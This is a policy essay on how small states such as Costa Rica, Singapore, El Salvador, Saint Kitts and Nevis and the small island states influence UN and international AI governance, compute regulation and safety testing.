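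The limit of two experts per country matters most for representation. It means that the 40 experts come from at least 20 countries and that Americans and Chinese can hold at most four seats between them, but it doesn't reserve any seats for small states.

It is hard to tell how much Costa Rica itself influenced these changes, because larger groups also wanted several of them. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, insisted on capacity-building and the full inclusion of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's delegate said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. The facilitators contributed a text that both groups and the United States allowed to pass. Within six months the United States turned against the panel and forced a vote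 on its members, but by then the panel had a legal basis and only Paraguay joined the objection.

Costa Rica has led a more ambitious negotiation with less effect. In 2017 one of its diplomats, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the UN conference that wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty won 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The AI resolution requires far less of powerful states. It forbids nothing, and its experts must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This made consensus possible, but it also means that no AI company has to change anything to comply.

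The panel has still changed practice, since 40 scientists now collect evidence that governments without their own experts can use. Tanner and colleagues report that its first assessment, in July 2026, put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

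### The Dialogue in Geneva

The co-chairs of each Global Dialogue choose its main topics and draft its summary. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets their appointment as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. All 193 UN member states could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations.

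Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The summary is closer to the governments' ranking. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and international cooperation. Loss of control over frontier models is not among the four, although the scientific panel warned at the same session that methods of control are lagging behind what AI agents can do.

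The co-chairs may only have recorded what governments told them. If so, small states had a large part in shaping the agenda and used it mostly for development. That is a reasonable choice for a country where many people lack a reliable connection, but it makes chairing a forum weak evidence of influence over safety rules. In Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants ask for more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and for inclusion that is more than symbolic.

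El Salvador has meanwhile stayed on good terms with Washington. Less than two weeks before the Dialogue it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, as did Costa Rica. Tanner and colleagues report that many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A government in that position has a reason to leave subjects Washington dislikes out of a summary, but there is no evidence that El Salvador did so.

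The next session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, and its ambassador will help lead the talks on priorities that the facilitators added to the resolution in 2025. This is probably the most influence any very small state has had over the AI agenda. It may not last, because the Assembly has scheduled no Dialogue after 2027 and will decide whether to continue it when it reviews the wider UN digital compact. Switzerland, another small state, will host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year.

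### Singapore's researchers and testers

Singapore has relied more on technical work than on chairing meetings. In April 2025 its government brought together more than 100 researchers, including some from rival American companies and Chinese universities. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* sorted the open research problems in AI safety into three groups: assessing risks, building systems that behave reliably, and controlling systems after release. It gave Chinese and American scientists a shared list of problems at a time when their governments agreed on little. The signatories did not promise to fund any of the research, and it's difficult to show that a laboratory changed its research plans because of the document.

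The testing institute has had a more visible effect. In May 2024 the government made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. Singapore then became the only small state among the ten founding members of the international network of such institutes. The Paris signatories now want to use that network to make test results more comparable. Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the testers found that people had to check the automated grading. A larger country with one dominant language might not have thought to run that test first. Anthropic's agreement of October 2026 to work with Singapore on evaluations suggests that a developer also values the country's testing skill.

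By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had endorsed Singapore's call for transparency about AI incidents, The Straits Times reported. The endorsement would amount to a change in conduct if OpenAI regularly sent incident reports to foreign governments, including those with no legal power to demand them.

Singapore has some experience of turning a principle into a working arrangement. It chaired a UN working group on the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025. The group set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, and agreed to create a permanent forum to succeed it. The United States, China and Russia all accepted this. *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, cited the group as proof that consensus is still possible. A directory for AI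 incidents would be a modest next step, but it would have to include AI companies, which usually know about an incident before any government does.

### Too few people to read a technical proposal

A seat is worth less to a delegation that cannot tell what a proposal would do. Suppose a draft agreement applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act already has such a line, at 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A Swiss diplomat would want to know whether a similar line would catch Apertus, the country's national model. A common rule of thumb gives the answer:

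operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Apertus model this is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24. That is under the line, but a successor twice as large would be over it. This number leaves out the computing that models do after training, which gives recent models much of their ability, so a dangerous model could also fall below the line.

Switzerland has engineers who could explain the technical issues, but Saint Kitts and Nevis would have to find them abroad. A team able to test frontier models might cost the country $20 million a year, the low end of what Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, or about $400 per resident. It would also need access to compute. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) describes a discussion at Duke University in which speakers warned that governments and researchers without affordable compute cannot test or audit AI systems at all.

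Participants at a meeting after the Geneva Dialogue asked for a safety system that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The public repository that the Paris signatories promised would help, because a ministry could read another country's test results without repeating the tests, though it would still have to trust whoever ran them. A small state could check whether that trust is justified, at little cost, by sending one or two people to work in a larger institute. South Korea has its own institute, so the two co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could share its staff.

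### What a host state can enforce

Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish three ways a government can make AI developers follow its rules. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading developers, and the European Union has a market that developers do not want to lose. A state with neither can still have jurisdiction over the data centres on its territory.

The EU gives small states a more definite effect on binding AI rules than any other forum does. Fifteen of its 27 members are small. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 members representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so any 13 small members voting together could stop an AI law. The 15 could not pass one alone, because they have only about 14% of the population.

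A state can use its authority over its territory to regulate the companies that run data centres there. It could require them to verify each customer's identity, keep records for the government, and refuse work from developers that have not passed an audit. Norway has taken a first step by requiring data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, which is the information an inspector needs first.

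A host state has more leverage over the owner of a data centre than over the developers who rent its chips. The owner can't move the building, so the state's bargaining position improves once the owner has paid for it. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, and governments used it for decades against foreign mining and oil companies. Developers, however, can send their next training run to another country within days. A small state that demanded an audit its neighbours did not require would mostly lose customers. The rule would be much harder to avoid if several hosts adopted it, or if one host had capacity that developers could not find elsewhere.

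A host state also needs US permission to replace ageing chips, so it can more easily enforce rules the US supports or accepts than rules the US opposes.

### Havens and inspectors

Some small hosts already have enough chips to matter to an international limit. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If each of the 6,144 chips at Hrazdan in Armenia performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the site would reach that threshold in about 190 days. The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak for Nvidia's recent chips in the number format common in training. With the 70,000 chips that Firebird plans by the end of 2027, the site would take about 17 days.

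If the United States and China agreed to limit training, a developer could try to move to a country outside the agreement, such as Armenia, much as companies move profits to tax havens. But the two powers could prevent most such moves without asking the host country. By the scientific panel's figures, only about 10% of large-scale AI computing is outside American and Chinese territory, and American companies operate part of that. In Armenia, for example, Firebird is an American company and buys from Nvidia under an American licence.

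A host country matters more where foreign laws are hard to enforce. Enforcement depends on someone noticing that chips declared for one warehouse have gone to another, or that a company's real owner is not the one on its paperwork. Singapore's authorities are investigating the Megaspeed case alongside American authorities. Panama, with about 4.5 million people, is in a similar position because cargo passes through its ports, though it has no part in making chips or critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that the first pilot under Pax Silica will use Panama's ports and customs to test a system that records where both come from.

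Agreements on other subjects give small territories two very different roles. The network that listens for nuclear test explosions has more than 300 stations and laboratories in 89 countries, including Iceland, Palau and Cabo Verde, because the sensors have to be spread round the world. These states contribute locations that money cannot replace. In 2000, by contrast, the OECD published a list of 35 tax havens, nearly all of them small states and territories, and threatened them with countermeasures under standards that its richer members had written. Most yielded. The OECD did not reorganise its forum on tax transparency to let them join on an equal footing until 2009.

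A 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues would treat countries that host AI in a similar way to how the OECD treated tax havens. An international body would certify whole countries as meeting safety standards, and members would stop trading AI-related goods with uncertified countries. A small host would have to comply quickly or lose access to chips, so its best chance to influence the standards would come before the body began work.

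Hosting inspections of AI models may give some small states more leverage. China's objection to foreigners seeing model weights might be easier to meet if the tests took place on neutral ground, under rules that China and the United States had both accepted and with staff from neither country. Switzerland and Singapore are good candidates because both have supercomputers and experience hosting rivals. No government has agreed to such an arrangement, and the inspectors would still need American-designed chips.

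### What non-producers would get in return

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain on AI would give small states little leverage, because most could never build a frontier model, so their promise not to build one would be worth little to the other side. Small states can instead offer cooperation on hosting, customs and inspections, and the legitimacy that comes from broad support.

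There are several proposals for what they might receive:

- **Access.** In Geneva the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for locked-in access to AI for developing countries. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised this.
- **Money.** The UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and Guterres has asked for about $3 billion. At Woodward and Rogoyski's cost of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, that would buy a cluster of 60,000 to 100,000 chips, roughly what Firebird plans for Armenia alone.
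- **Shared computing.** Speakers at Duke recommended pools that several countries own together. Connerly adds that the members would first have to agree on who may join, who pays, who gets priority and how to settle disputes, or the largest contributors would decide everything.
- **Partnership with one power.** Pax Silica plans three awards of $1 million to $50 million each. China offers membership of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish, and Chinese companies release open models. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought that the models had done more for other countries than Chinese diplomacy had.

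Shared computing and money paid in advance protect a small state better than a promise of access, because a supplier state cannot easily take them back. The proposals rarely tie help to safety commitments, although governments want help and most other groups want the commitments. A deal that offered both might win over some of the 118 countries outside the main initiatives. One recurring theme in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* is help that lets countries shape and govern AI as well as use it. Such help would also give delegations the staff they lack.

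### The small islands and 1.5°C

Climate diplomacy is the best test of what states without material power can achieve. The 39 members of the Alliance of Small Island States produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases and have almost nothing to withhold from large emitters. In 2008 and 2009 they began to demand that global warming be limited to 1.5°C, when most governments were discussing 2°C. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, governments kept the 2°C limit but promised to consider 1.5°C later. A review by scientists and negotiators then concluded that 2°C of warming was not safe.

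At the 2015 Paris climate talks, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, organised a coalition that grew to include the EU and the United States. The agreement commits governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In return, the islands accepted a clause in the accompanying decision that rules out using the agreement's article on climate damage as a basis for liability or compensation.

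The 1.5°C wording led to changes that the islands could not have brought about directly. At the Paris climate conference, governments asked the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, for a report on 1.5°C of warming. The report, published in 2018, found that emissions would have to fall to net zero around 2050 to stay within that limit, and many governments and companies adopted that date. In 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an opinion that Vanuatu had campaigned for, which treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal that states had agreed on.

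The effect on emissions has been much smaller. In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time in a calendar year, and the UN Environment Programme projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under present policies. Countries had expected more than 3°C when they met in Paris, so the agreement may have helped, though cheaper solar panels and batteries did too. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed a scheme to compensate islands for rising seas, but governments did not agree to set up a fund for climate damage until 2022, and the first pledges came to less than $1 billion.

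Small states could copy in AI some of what helped the islands. The islands agreed on one number, 1.5°C, that scientists could study, and made up for their tiny delegations by borrowing lawyers and researchers from sympathetic organisations abroad. An AI counterpart to 1.5°C might be a specific ability that no developer should release without outside tests, such as breaking into a defended network unaided. The UN's AI panel has a mandate much like the IPCC's, to inform policy without prescribing it, and its experts can write briefs on single topics. The Saint Kitts and South Korean co-chairs could ask governments in 2027 to propose one.

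The island states' other advantages in climate talks do not carry over to AI. Climate conferences decide by consensus, so a determined group could hold up the whole agreement, while the United States and China can settle AI matters without anyone else. Rising seas threaten the islands more than almost anyone, which gave them a moral claim that small states do not have over AI. Small states also have less time to influence AI rules. The islands needed about seven years to get their temperature target into a treaty. The UN panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double 12 to 21 times in seven years.
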